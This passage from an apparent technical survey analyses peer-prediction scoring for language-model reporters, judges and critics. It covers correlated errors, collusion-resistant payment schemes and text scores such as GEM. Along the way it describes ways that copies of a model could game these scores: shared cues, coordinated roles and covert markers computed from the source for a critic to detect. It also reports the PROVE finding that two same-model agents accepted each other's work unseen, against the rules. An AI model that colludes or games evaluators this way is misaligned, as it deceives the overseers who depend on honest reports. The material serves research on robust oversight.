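When the reporters are language models, the principal can compare a copy either with another copy or with a different model. *LLMs as a Jury* reports error correlations of 0.68 for copies and 0.47 for models from different families. The table applies these correlations to the summary example under Dasgupta and Ghosh's score.

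| Pair of honest reporters | Matches | Average score | Wrong when they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 68% | 0.18 | 5.9% |
| Different families | 83% | 0.33 | 13.9% |
| Copies of one model | 90% | 0.40 | 16.6% |

Pairing reporters from different model families lowers both the score and the share of matches that are wrong. But most of the excess over independent reporters remains, because different models share many errors.

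The choice of peer matters more if copies follow a rule of their own. Copies that use the even-letter rule earn 0.50 when paired with each other and nothing when paired with an honest model from another family. At the correlations above, honesty pays more than the rule once at least 24% of a copy's peers come from the other family. Errors shared across families favor honesty because they raise the payment for honest answers.

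Pairing reporters from different model families doesn't help if both families use the same cue. Repeating the user's opinion or picking the first option could then score just as well across families as within one.

### When one model supplies most of the reporters

Agarwal and colleagues pick each peer at random from all the other reporters. If most of the reporters are copies of one model, those copies will mostly be paired with one another, and they will also supply most of the pairs from which the principal learns a common table.

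Suppose there are eight copies of the accurate grader A and two of the harsh grader B. Of the 45 possible pairs, 28 consist of two copies of A, and only 16 combine A with B. A table learned from all the reports therefore rewards only exact matches. If the principal weights the pairs so that each family counts equally, the table also treats "strong" and "fair" as agreement. These are the average payments for honest grades:

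| Scoring table | Peers | Each copy of A | Each copy of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One table, all pairs equal | Anyone | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| One table, families equal | Anyone | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| One table per pair of families | Anyone | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| One table per pair of families | Other family only | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Separate tables let B earn a reasonable amount for honest grades, but A still earns more because its peers are mostly copies of itself. Pairing only across families removes this advantage. When the tables are right, honesty is the best rule against each possible peer, so restricting the choice of peers doesn't weaken the guarantee.

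It also reduces what copies can gain from a cue. In a pool of eight copies and two reporters from another family, only 22% of a copy's peers come from the other family. At the correlations in the previous example, a copy would average 0.389 by following the even-letter rule and 0.383 by reporting honestly. If all its peers came from the other family, it would average 0 with the rule and 0.33 by reporting honestly.

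The principal also has to decide what counts as a family. Company names are a poor guide, since models from different companies can make nearly identical mistakes. Grouping reporters by their answers would put such models together. But the principal can't tell from reports alone whether two models agree because both are accurate or because they share errors.

### Judges built from different models

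Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) scored a mixed panel with the determinant mechanism in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*. One model, the generator, answers multiple-choice questions, and three other reporters act as judges. All have about 7 billion parameters. One judge is the same model as the generator, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and another is a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, so the panel is not very diverse. The method works in four steps:

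1. Each judge says whether the generator's answers to a batch of eight questions are correct.
2. The principal scores each pair of judges with the determinant mechanism, multiplying the determinants from the two halves of the batch. A judge earns the sum of its scores with the other two judges.
3. Each judge's probabilities of saying "correct" and "incorrect" shift towards whichever answer would raise its payment. The update, known as online mirror descent, multiplies each probability by an exponential factor and rescales the results to add up to 1.
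4. After ten rounds of updates, the judges vote. The generator's own probabilities shift towards answers that fit the majority verdict.

The updates change only the probabilities of answers, not the models' weights.

Chen and colleagues prove that each judge's regret over *T* rounds grows at most in proportion to √*T*. Regret is the difference between what the judge earns and what the best fixed policy would have earned. The bound on average regret per round therefore falls by a factor of ten when there are 100 times as many rounds. The proof assumes that the judge stays close to an honest policy and that its payment is a concave function of its policy there. They also prove that the judges converge to a unique, honest equilibrium. This can hold only near an honest starting point, because swapping all the answers is also an equilibrium of the determinant mechanism.

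The table compares accuracy on school science questions (ARC), a broad test (MMLU) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The second column gives the best result among four other ways of choosing answers, each followed by a majority vote.

| Benchmark | Best alternative vote | Best judge alone | Vote after updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.6% | 90.4% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.0% | 82.9% | 87.0% |
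| MMLU | 60.0% | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 18.1% | 17.4% | 22.5% |

The largest gain over the alternatives is nearly 11 percentage points, on MMLU. The gains over the best single judge are 1 to 8 points. The GPQA result is still below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The gains probably don't come from greater honesty. On ARC-Challenge, the DeepSeek judge built on Qwen improved from 57% to 86%. Reporting its own signals honestly could explain this only if the judge had known many more of the right answers from the start. The payment formula can also reward a judge for moving toward its peers' views. With four questions in each half of the batch, the determinant is 16 times the covariance of two judges' reports. If the other half's determinant is positive, a judge gains by becoming more likely to say "correct" on questions where its peer is more likely than usual to say it.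 The updates can therefore copy the peers' views into each judge's answers, one question at a time. Chen and colleagues describe the judges as learning from one another. The determinant mechanism's proof of honesty, by contrast, assumes that a judge applies one fixed rule to its own signals.

Chen and colleagues also assume that the judges' signals are independent given the truth. They justify this by noting that the judges run separately, but they don't measure whether the judges' errors are related. Running the judges separately stops them from seeing one another's answers, but it doesn't remove errors they share because of their training. The payments don't need this independence, but the majority vote is less reliable without it.

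A rough check using the published accuracies suggests that the judges shared errors on ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. If their original errors had been independent, at least two of the three judges would have been right on 89.2% of ARC-Easy questions and 74.5% of ARC-Challenge questions, but the majority vote before the updates was right on only 84.2% and 70.7%. On MMLU, the expected and actual figures were nearly equal. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu concludes that shared pretraining breaks the independence assumption for a panel of code reviewers, and withdraws the claim that the panel beats its best member until there is a harder test.

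## Coalitions of reporters and payments that resist them

Using a mix of models on a panel limits what copies of the same model can gain from a shared cue, but those copies can still act as a group. Reporters collude when they jointly choose their answering rules to earn more than they would by reporting honestly.

### Forms of collusion

Jurca and Faltings distinguish coalitions by whether they include all the reporters or only some, whether the members follow one rule or take different roles, and whether they share their payments. It also matters whether members can tell one another their signals before reporting.

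Copies with the same prompt follow the same rule, but different prompts, or even just a different seat number in each, would let them take different roles. Copies that care about their total pay behave as if they shared payments. Running copies separately stops them from exchanging signals, but a shared memory or conversation would let them do so.

| Coalition | What payments can achieve | When copies fit |
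|---|---|---|
| All reporters, one rule | Honesty is the only equilibrium, if rules involve no randomness | Copies fill every seat and have the same prompt |
| All reporters, different roles | No other equilibrium is better for everyone, but dishonest ones remain | Copies fill every seat and have different prompts |
| All reporters, shared payments | Nothing | Copies fill every seat and care about their total pay |
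| Some reporters, separate payments | Honesty is the colluders' only equilibrium, and sometimes their best choice whatever the other colluders do | Copies fill some seats and each cares about its own pay |
| Some reporters, shared payments | The coalition earns most by submitting the right number of yes reports | Copies fill some seats and care about their total pay |

If a reporter knows all the other reports before answering, no payments can make honesty strictly best, because the answer that pays more against those reports is the same whatever the reporter saw.

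### Finding the payments

Jurca and Faltings (2007), in *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments*, use linear programming to find the cheapest set of payments that satisfies a list of linear conditions. Each payment depends on the reporter's answer and on how many of the other reporters said yes. One group of conditions makes honesty better than misreporting by a chosen margin, and another makes collusion unstable or unprofitable. The method isn't detail-free, because the principal has to know the prior, the reliability of the signals and the number of colluders.

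Their example is a plumber who has an 80% chance of being good. Clients of a good plumber are satisfied 90% of the time, and clients of a bad one 15% of the time. Four clients each report "good" or "bad" service, and each must earn at least $1 more by reporting honestly than by misreporting. The cheapest payment scheme that meets this requirement rewards clients only when all four reports agree, which makes it easy to exploit.

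To make honesty the only equilibrium, the principal instead rewards a client for agreeing with exactly two of the other three. In *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, a client who does so earns $12.37 for reporting "bad" and $6.29 for reporting "good", while a client who contradicts three others who agree earns a token amount. The scheme needs at least four reporters because "bad" must pay more than "good" at some number of "good" reports from the others, "good" must pay more at some higher number, and the others cannot be unanimous at either number.

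A cheaper version pays a client $4.52 for reporting "bad" and $1.26 for reporting "good" when exactly two others agree, and just under $1.30 for either report when all four agree. It allows dishonest equilibria, but none that pays every client more than honesty does. The table shows the average payment per client when all four follow the same rule.

| What every client does | Cheapest payments | Honesty as the only equilibrium | Cheaper collusion-resistant version |
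|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | $1.15 | $1.82 | $1.30 |
| Always says "good" | $1.55 | $0 | just under $1.30 |
| Always says "bad" | $3.27 | $0 | just under $1.30 |
| Swaps the answers | $1.88 | $2.55 | $1.69 |
| Says "good" at random 25% of the time | $1.04 | $4.14 | $1.89 |

Both resistant versions stop clients from profiting by always giving the same answer, but swapping still pays more than honesty. Jurca and Faltings keep swapping from being an equilibrium by adjusting the payments so that a client who had bad service earns at least as much by reporting it, even if everyone else swaps. This protects against clients who would leave the coalition when it suited them, but not against copies whose shared rule changes for all of them at once.

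The adjustment is also impossible in the summary example. Because yes and no are equally likely, the incentive to swap when all peers swap is exactly as strong as the incentive to be honest when all peers are honest. Jurca and Faltings state their result for all priors, but it fails in this case.

A more serious gap is that Jurca and Faltings consider only rules without randomness. They think people are unlikely to use random rules, and they leave those as an open question. Under the payments meant to make honesty the only equilibrium, clients could ignore the service and each say "good" at random about 66% of the time. They would earn $2.80 each, and none could gain by switching alone. Language models normally generate text by random sampling, so such a rule is much more plausible for copies of a model than for people.

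### Different roles and shared payments

If all the reporters can take different roles, there is always an uninformative equilibrium without random answers. Honesty can pay only if yes pays better than no for some number of yes reports from the others. Suppose that this many reporters plus one always say yes and the rest always say no. Then nobody who says yes wants to switch. If a reporter who says no would rather say yes, that reporter switches, and this repeats until nobody wants to switch or everyone says yes. Either way, the result is an equilibrium.

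With the $12.37 payment, for example, three clients could always say "bad" while the fourth always says "good". The three would earn $12.37 each and the fourth only the token amount, but nobody could gain by switching alone. Jurca and Faltings remove this equilibrium by paying the token to a client who agrees with three unanimous reports, instead of to one who contradicts them. The fourth client then prefers to join the others, which leaves all four with almost nothing.

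This works only if the clients keep their own payments. A coalition that pools them would keep the fourth client in place and divide $37.11 among four, or $9.28 each. No payments can keep such a coalition honest if it includes every reporter. Copies that can't tell their seats apart can only approximate such roles by answering at random, which is how they reach $4.14 in the table. A seat number in the prompt would let them earn the full $9.28.

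### When some reporters stay honest

Honest reporters outside the coalition help the principal, even if the principal doesn't know which ones they are. In the four-client scheme with a token for unanimity, one honest client is enough to make honesty the only equilibrium for the other three, if random rules are again excluded.

A stronger requirement is that honesty be each colluder's best choice whatever the other colluders report. No payments can achieve this when colluders make up more than half of the reporters, because the other colluders can then offset any pattern of honest reports. When colluders make up half or fewer, suitable payments often exist. In the plumber example, payments that resist two colluders out of four cost $1.25 per honest report, only 10 cents more than the cheapest payments.

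Jurca and Faltings also computed payments for 5,000 randomly generated problems with 5 to 25 reporters. At least 96% of the problems had payments that resisted coalitions of up to half the reporters. The cost barely rose with the number of colluders until they made up about a third of the reporters, then grew exponentially.

When colluders share payments, the principal has to make honesty maximise their total pay rather than each member's own. Jurca and Faltings prove that one honest reporter is enough to do this, even if all the other reporters collude and share their signals. The principal treats the coalition as a single reporter whose report is its number of yes answers. That number determines a forecast of the honest reporter's answer, and the coalition's total pay is the forecast's score under a proper scoring rule. Individual members may still lie, as long as the number of yes answers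 is right.

Suppose that three copies of a model and one honest reporter judge a summary, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If none, one, two or three of the copies saw yes, the honest reporter will say yes with probability 0.21, 0.32, 0.68 or 0.79, respectively. Because the last two probabilities are close, misreporting three yes signals as two lowers the coalition's expected log score by only 0.030, whereas misreporting lowers a single reporter's by 0.271. Payments must therefore be about nine times as large for the coalition as for a single reporter to make honesty at least a dollar better than misreporting.

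Shared errors undermine this scheme. If the three copies always see the same signal, three yes signals are no better evidence than one. The copies then expect the honest reporter to say yes with probability 0.68, but the principal's payment rule scores three yes reports as a forecast of 0.79. If the copies can take different roles, they earn the most by submitting two yes reports and one no.

Jurca and Faltings mention the related weakness that payments designed for a large coalition may fail against a smaller one, whose beliefs are less precise. They still expect such payments to work in practice. Three identical copies count as three reporters but know only as much as one. The principal would need to know both how many copies there are and how their errors are related.

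### Tolerating arbitrary reporters

In *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*, Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang (2021) assume that a fraction α of the reporters may see one another's signals, coordinate and report anything, perhaps to sabotage the results. The remaining reporters each maximise their own pay. The aim is to keep honesty worthwhile for them, without trying to influence the coalition.

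The guarantee is informed truthfulness for these ordinary reporters, with a margin of error ε, whatever the adversaries do.

The simplest version needs no knowledge of the prior. The principal pairs each reporter with a random peer and pays the reporter an estimate of the mutual information between their reports, using the measure behind correlated agreement. With many reporters and questions, ε is about 4α. Honest reports earn an average of 0.18 in the summary example, so the guarantee excludes uninformative answers only if fewer than about 4.5% of reporters are adversaries.

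A more elaborate version makes the error shrink as the numbers of reporters and questions grow. It assumes that every pair of reporters has the same joint distribution of signals, and compares honesty only with cases where the ordinary reporters all use the same rule. For each reporter, the principal does the following:

1. Divide the questions among the peers, so that each peer supplies a separate batch of paired answers.
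2. Use a learning algorithm that tolerates corrupted batches to estimate how often each pair of answers occurs. An adversary can corrupt its own batch but not the others.
3. Pay the reporter the mutual information calculated from this estimate.

Qiao and Valiant's learning algorithm is guaranteed to work only when at most one batch in 900 is corrupt. Tolerating a single adversary therefore requires more than 900 reporters. Schoenebeck and colleagues point out that a better algorithm would directly raise the limit on corrupt batches.

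They also describe a version that estimates the true answers and compares each reporter's answers with those estimates. It tolerates at most a third as many adversaries and requires reporters' errors to be independent given the truth, a condition that copies violate.

### Counting models instead of reporters

All of these limits are fractions of reporters. Copies of a model share a rule, so if the model is dishonest, all of its copies are, and the principal has to treat them as one coalition. On a panel of 100 reporters with 20 copies of each of five models, one dishonest model makes a coalition of 20%, two make 40% and three make 60%.

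For a panel on which every model has the same number of seats, the limits become:

| Guarantee | Limit on dishonest seats | Models needed to tolerate one dishonest model |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty as each colluder's best choice | Half, where suitable payments exist | 2 |
| The same, at little extra cost | About a third | 3 |
| Random peers, in the summary example | About 4.5% | 23 |
| Learning from batches | Less than 1 in 900 | More than 900 |

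Adding more copies of each model doesn't change these numbers, and adding more models helps only if they behave independently. If copies fill most of the seats and share a dishonest rule, they exceed all of these limits.

The figures in the first two rows also assume that the other models report honestly. Schoenebeck and colleagues assume only that the ordinary reporters respond to their own pay, but copies that change their rule together don't meet that assumption either.

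A principal who chooses which model each reporter runs on knows how many reporters share a model so, unlike with a human crowd, it doesn't have to guess the size of the coalition. The principal loses this advantage if the reporters are people who may be secretly using a model.

### Two copies that judge each other's work

In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied two agents that ran on the same model and checked each other's work over ten episodes, with memory of earlier episodes. In each episode, each agent completed its own task and then accepted or rejected the other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept only after receiving the other's complete work log. In the main setting, messages were too short to carry the log, so the rules required both agents to reject.

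After each episode, the agents learned whether their verdicts matched the actual quality of the work. This feedback favoured breaking the rule. If a peer's work is right with probability *p*, a verdict accepting it unseen matches its quality with probability *p*, and a verdict rejecting it matches with probability 1 − *p*. The agents were right about 87% of the time, so accepting matched far more often than rejecting.

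Luo and colleagues call an episode collusive if both agents accept without the log. They also count the interactions with any such episode, and those in which collusion becomes the settled pattern. They tested Qwen3.6-27B on ten task sequences that it hadn't trained on.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Collusive episodes | 65% | 1% |
| Interactions with any collusion | 100% | 10% |
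| Interactions with settled collusion | 100% | 0% |

In training, accepting work without the log always scored −1, and rejecting it without the log scored 0. With the log, a correct verdict scored +1 and a wrong one −1. Training also rewarded the agents for getting their own tasks right, and their success at those tasks did not detectably change. When messages could carry the log, trained agents that received it accepted work about as often as before training.

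A penalty for accepting bad work would be a less reliable remedy. Luo and colleagues calculate that if a right verdict scores +1 and a wrong one −1, the extra penalty would have to exceed about 11 when peers are right 87% of the time. The required penalty grows without limit as peers become more reliable.

Accepting unseen work paid off for each agent whatever the other did, so the agents had no need to coordinate, and this isn't quite collusion in Jurca and Faltings's sense. Tests that paired a trained agent with an untrained one support this. The untrained agent accepted without the log in 69% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when its peer was also untrained. The trained agent did so in only 8.5%. Copies can therefore reach the same dishonest pattern simply because they respond alike to the same rewards, and payments that only make coalitions unstable wouldn't prevent it.

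The remedy also used correct answers, which a principal in peer prediction lacks, to set the rewards for correct verdicts and for the agents' own tasks. The penalty for accepting without evidence does not need them, because a program can compare texts to check whether the log arrived.

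## Scoring written answers by the information they share

The mechanisms described so far have reporters choose from a short list of answers. They don't work for reviews, summaries or explanations. Two careful reviewers of the same paper almost never write the same text, so paying only for exact matches would pay almost nobody. The principal also can't learn from past reports which texts tend to go together, since nearly every pair of texts occurs only once. And no reporter could state a probability for every review a peer might write.

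A language model can supply the missing probabilities. It assigns a probability to each successive word or word fragment, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text. With Ann's review in the prompt, the model can estimate how likely Ben's review is given Ann's. The method of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser needed the prior to calculate this probability.

### Generative peer prediction

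Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, proposed the first peer prediction method for free text. Ann earns

log P(Ben's review | Ann's review),

where P comes from the language model. This is a log score, so if the model's probabilities are accurate and Ben reads carefully and reports honestly, Ann does best by doing the same. If inaccurate probabilities cost an honest reporter at most ε in expected log score, Ann can gain at most ε by misreporting. As in the original method, the guarantee doesn't cover rules that every reporter follows.

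A second version also puts a synopsis, such as the paper's abstract, in the prompt. Suppose Ben criticises a flaw in an experiment. The model gives this criticism a probability of 1% with an empty prompt, 2% after a review that restates the abstract, and 8% after a careful review. Without the synopsis, the review that restates the abstract scores ln 2, or 0.69, and the careful review scores ln 8, or 2.08. With the abstract already in the prompt, the baseline is 2%, so restating it scores 0 and the careful review scores ln 4, or 1.39.

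Lu and colleagues tested both versions on reviews from ICLR 2020, a machine-learning conference whose reviews are public. They replaced a human review with one by GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 and compared how well the original and the replacement predicted another human's review. In some tests, they first rewrote all the reviews as a standard list of judgments to remove differences in style. The table gives the average fall in score over 500 comparisons. Scores in different rows are on different scales.

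| Text scored | Human replaced by GPT-4 | Human replaced by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.5 (a slight rise) | 8.1 |
| Rewritten | 2.9 | 10.0 |
| Original, given the abstract | 12.9 | 13.8 |
| Rewritten, given the abstract | 5.4 | 9.2 |

On the original text, without the abstract in the prompt, GPT-4's reviews scored as well as human ones. Lu and colleagues suspect that this is because most reviews begin by summarising the paper, which GPT-4 does well. With the abstract in the prompt, both models scored far below humans but were hard to tell apart until the reviews were rewritten. This is probably because the two models write in a similar style, which the score was partly measuring.

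### GEM and its manipulation tests

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, turned the method into a way of evaluating models, called GEM. It subtracts the log probability of Ben's review with no other review in the prompt:

log P(Ben's review | Ann's review) − log P(Ben's review).

Ann can't affect the second term, so her incentives don't change. If the probabilities are right, the average score is the mutual information between the two reviews. A variant, GEM-S, includes a synopsis in both terms. GPT-4o first rewrites each review as separate lines beginning "The reviewer appreciates", "criticizes", "questions" or "suggests", leaving out the paper's topic and methods. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, then supplies the probabilities.

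The researchers altered human reviews of 300 papers from ICLR 2023 and compared GEM with asking GPT-4o to grade the reviews directly. The table gives the resulting change in score, in standard deviations. The score should fall after the first three alterations, which remove information, and shouldn't rise after the last three, which add none.

| Change to the review | GPT-4o as judge | GEM | GEM-S |
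|---|---|---|---|
| Every other sentence deleted | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| The gaps filled in by GPT-4o | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| Replaced by a review based on the abstract alone | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Rephrased by GPT-4o | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Rephrased by Llama 3.1 | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Padded with meaningless sentences | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

The judge gave higher scores to reviews that a model had invented from the abstract alone than to real reviews. But on a separate set of student reviews, its scores matched an instructor's grades slightly better than GEM's did, with rank correlations of 0.54 for the judge, 0.48 for GEM-S and 0.43 for GEM.

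The choice of synopsis can change whether models or humans score higher. When Xu and colleagues (2024) scored reviews by 20 language models, several large models beat the average human reviewer under GEM, and also under GEM-S with the abstract as the synopsis. When the synopsis also included the strengths and weaknesses stated by the reviewed paper's authors, humans scored highest. The researchers think models repeat the authors' assessments, while human reviewers don't.

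### Asking whether two answers have the same source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, replace these probabilities with a simpler question. They show two answers to a language model, called the critic, and ask whether both could come from the same source, such as the same article. The score is the share of same-source pairs that the critic recognises (its true-positive rate) minus the share of different-source pairs that it wrongly accepts (its false-positive rate).

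This applies the idea of correlated agreement to text, with a critic in place of the scoring table. In the summary example, a critic that answers "same source" whenever two yes-or-no reports match has a true-positive rate of 0.68 and a false-positive rate of 0.50. The difference is 0.18, the same score that honest reporters received before.

The score is a lower bound on a measure of shared information called total variation, which is the largest difference between the pass rates of same-source and different-source pairs on any yes-or-no test. The critic is one such test, so its difference can't exceed total variation. Apart from sampling noise, a poor critic therefore understates the information that two sets of answers share. GEM lacks this protection and will overstate what two reviews share if its model badly underestimates how common a phrase is.

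Total variation also can't exceed 1, whereas one pair of texts can add any amount to a log score. Robertson and Koyejo prove that this affects how much shared information a principal can establish from *N* pairs without knowing how answers are distributed. No method can reliably certify more than ln(2*kN*²) for Shannon's mutual information, the measure behind GEM, or more than 1 − 1/(2*kN*²) for total variation. The constant *k* sets the risk of exceeding the limit, which at *k* = 20 is 5% on top of the method's own error rate. With 100 pairs, the limits are 12.9 and almost exactly 1. Ten times as many pairs raise the first limit by only 4.6, and the second is already close to its maximum of 1.

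The theorem covers methods that count how often pairs of answers recur and ignore what the answers mean. This critic is a language model that reads the answers, so the theorem is a reason to prefer a bounded measure but doesn't prove that the critic is hard to fool.

In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini answered under about 30 different instructions in each of ten areas of translation, summarisation and peer review. Some called for faithful work, some for a change of style, and others for distortion or minimal effort. The same-source score separated good-faith answers from the rest by at least half a standard deviation in all ten areas. A GPT-4o-mini judge that compared the quality of answers reached that margin in nine areas when it saw the source and in four when it didn't. In three areas, the judge without the source rated the bad answers higher on average.

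Robertson and Koyejo then edited summaries of Reddit posts by changing the case of every fifth character, inserting formatting tags, adding a fixed string of padding, or inserting short markers computed from the context. The table shows the probability that a pair of faithful answers outscores a pair in which one answer is bad (0.5 is chance).

| Edit | Same-source score | Generative peer prediction | Judge with source | Judge without source |
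|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed case | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Formatting tags | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Padding | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Computed markers | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Without edits, the first three figures were 0.77, 0.64 and 0.66. The judge's results also benefited from averaging each answer's record over many comparisons.

The edits raised the average same-source score by 0.03 to 0.11. Changing the case of letters can't add information about a post, so that part of the rise must come from the critic doing better on the edited text. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) state that if a score is always within ε of the true shared information, a manipulation that adds no information can raise it by at most 2ε. But ε may be large for strange texts that the scoring model handles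 badly.

Their own variant splits one answer into separate statements and has the critic judge whether the other answer supports each one. It then subtracts the support for statements taken from an answer about a different item. In tests on peer review, summaries and question answering, this score was the most robust overall, ahead of GEM, generative peer prediction and the original same-source score. Language-model judges again agreed most closely with human ratings but were easier to manipulate.

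### Fewer comparisons

Comparing every pair of 30 reporters in both orders takes 870 critic calls per item. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (Robertson, 2025) reduces this number by treating a reporter's score on an item as the reporter's ability minus the item's difficulty. The principal can then compute only some of the scores and predict the rest.

On summaries of medical papers, predicting from a third of the scores gave a typical error of 0.117, compared with 0.111 when using 80%. The ranking of reporters barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.97). The predicted scores were nearly as accurate for peer reviews, but a faithful reporter outranked a bad one only 65% of the time, compared with 97% for the medical summaries. Computing more of the scores wouldn't help much, because the scores themselves hardly separate good reviews from bad ones.

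### What copies share besides knowledge

All these methods assume that two answers are independent given the source. Copies of a model with the same prompt meet this condition if they answer in separate runs, but the methods still count anything the copies habitually take from the source as shared information, useful or not.

Some shared habits are the same for every item. Suppose two copies end every review with the same arbitrary ten-digit number. Because the number also appears in their reviews of different papers, it doesn't help a critic recognise reviews of the same paper, and it doesn't raise the same-source score. GEM without rewriting would add about 23, the natural logarithm of ten billion, because its baseline is the probability the scoring model assigns to the number, not how often these reporters write it.

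Rewriting would remove the number, but it would leave a fixed opinion, such as a request for more baselines in every review. To cancel the opinion too, the principal could subtract the log probability of Ben's review given Ann's review of a *different* paper.

Other habits vary with the item, so subtracting across items can't remove them. If two copies each write only the paper's title, a good critic can always tell whether two answers come from the same paper, so the copies earn the maximum score of 1 without reading the rest of the paper. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that reporters could add shared but unhelpful detail, but they didn't test reporters that try to do this.

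Their peer-review results suggest that this can happen without any attempt at manipulation. Faithful reviews scored 0.901 on average, reviews written with minimal effort 0.894, and reviews that misstated the paper's results 0.893. Human reviews scored only 0.818. The other reviews in the pool came from GPT-4o-mini, so a human review had mostly model-written peers. When Lu and colleagues used human peers, human reviews scored highest. The two studies used different scores and papers, but the contrast fits a warning from Xu and colleagues (2024) that GEM may unfairly rank GPT-4o highest if all the reviews come from GPT-4o.

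To limit the effect of style, Lu and colleagues and the GEM study rewrote the reviews, and Robertson and Koyejo had all their reviewers follow one template. These steps make the form of the answers more uniform but don't change the content the answers share.

Conditioning on a synopsis removes more, including the title and anything else that follows from the abstract. A similar correction to the same-source score would replace the answers about other papers with reviews the shared model writes from the abstract alone. If copies of the model only restate the abstract, their reviews would then match these substitutes as well as they match each other, and would score about zero.

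As with labels, though, honest copies score zero if the baseline includes everything the shared model would write after reading the full paper. If the baseline includes only the abstract, a misreading of page six that every copy shares still scores as high as a real discovery on that page.

### When the scorer is a copy too

A principal may also use the reporters' own model as the scorer. This problem is separate from the reporters sharing a model with one another, and the principal can avoid it by choosing a different scorer.

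The scorer may give higher scores to text in its own style. When Xu and colleagues (2024) used a Llama model instead of GPT-4o to rewrite the reviews, rephrasing by another Llama model raised GEM scores by 0.12 standard deviations, while rephrasing by GPT-4o lowered them by 0.13. Meaningless padding also raised scores, by 0.14, so the increase may instead have occurred because the Llama model that rewrote the reviews was worse at removing superficial material.

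In Robertson and Koyejo's main experiments, GPT-4o-mini served as every reporter, the critic and the judge. Replacing the critic with Llama 3.3 70B separated good answers from bad about as well on the medical summaries. It separated them less well on translations, but that test had only 30 items. In Robertson's follow-up, critics built on GPT-4o-mini and a Llama model ranked the reporters similarly (correlation 0.87). The results therefore don't depend much on the critic sharing the reporters' model. No test used a mixture of models as reporters, so we don't know how much of the measured information came from the reporters' common habits.

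Robertson and Koyejo's scheme rewards the critic with the sum of the reporters' scores, so the critic gains by detecting as much shared information as it can. This creates another risk if the critic and the reporters are all copies and training rewards them together, because they all gain from any code that marks answers about the same source. The reporters could put a few characters computed from the source into each answer, and the critic could learn to look only for those. The score would be close to 1 and would correctly measure the information the answers share.

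## Rewarding models for helping to predict one another

Qiu and colleagues use a text score of this kind to evaluate and train language models. They adapted Schoenebeck and Yu's mechanism, in which an expert predicts one reporter's answer before and after seeing another's. Their expert is a separate language model, which can be far smaller than the models that answer the questions.

### How the score works

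Suppose two reporters, Ann and Ben, have each written an answer to the same question. Ann's score takes three steps:

1. The expert sees the question, along with three earlier questions and Ben's answers to those. It then assigns a probability to the answer that Ben actually gave to the new question.
2. The expert does this again, but now it also sees Ann's answers to all four questions.
3. Ann earns the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first, as in GEM.

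Every reporter takes both roles with every other reporter. If there are several experts, each scores every pair. Answers are several hundred words long, so the score depends mostly on the written reasoning.

In the summary example, an expert that knows the right probabilities gives Ben a 50% chance of saying yes, and raises it to 68% after Ann says yes. Ann earns ln(0.68/0.50), or +0.31, if Ben says yes, and ln(0.32/0.50), or −0.45, if he says no. If Ben is honest, she averages +0.07 by being honest too and −0.21 by swapping her answers.

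### What the theorems cover

The first theorem assumes that the reporters and experts all share a prior. Honesty is then a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, for the same reason as in the method of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher average reward, because the average reward for honest reporters is the mutual information between their signals, and distorting the reports can't increase it.

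This second claim holds for reporters but not for experts. An expert's score is the sum of its two log probabilities. If all reporters always say yes and the expert knows it, the expert scores zero, the highest possible. With honest reporters in the summary example, it averages −1.32. The proof covers only reporters, which caused no problems in the experiments because the experts weren't trained. But in slides about the work, Qiu and colleagues list training all three roles together as a future direction, and an expert trained on this score would gain from reporters who reveal nothing.

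The comparison between equilibria also requires the expert's predictions to reflect the rules the reporters follow. If two reporters always say yes, but the expert initially gives yes a 50% probability and raises it to 68% after seeing one yes, each reporter earns 0.31, more than four times the honest average. The three earlier answers in the prompt should help the expert detect such a habit. A shared cue is harder to detect, and the theorem excludes it by assuming that each report depends only on the reporter's private answer. If copies follow the even-letter rule, each earns up to ln 2, or 0.69, from an expert that can't count letters but has learned that the copies always match.

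The second theorem drops the shared prior. Each reporter and expert has a prior drawn at random from the same population, and the principal averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms. Two constants limit how extreme the priors can be. *I*₀ is the most that one reporter's answer can change the log probability of another's, and *L*₀ is the largest gap between the log probabilities that two priors give to the same answer. Suppose there are at least

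16(*I*₀ + *L*₀)/ε × log((*I*₀ + *L*₀)/ε + *A*/δ)

reporters and at least as many experts, where *A* is the number of possible answers. Then, with probability 1 − δ, no reporter can gain more than ε by deviating alone from honesty.

The required groups are very large. In the summary example, setting *I*₀ + *L*₀ to 0.65 allows for priors that put the share of yes answers between roughly 45% and 55%. With that value, and with ε and δ both at 0.05, the formula requires more than 800 reporters and as many experts. If answers can be any text of up to 1,023 characters, it requires about a million of each, even with the same constants. Smaller groups may be enough in practice, but the main experiments used four reporters and one expert.

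Copies of one model share a prior, so adding copies doesn't add the variety that the second theorem requires. Copies also don't fully meet the first theorem's condition, because the expert must share their prior too, and a much smaller model won't.

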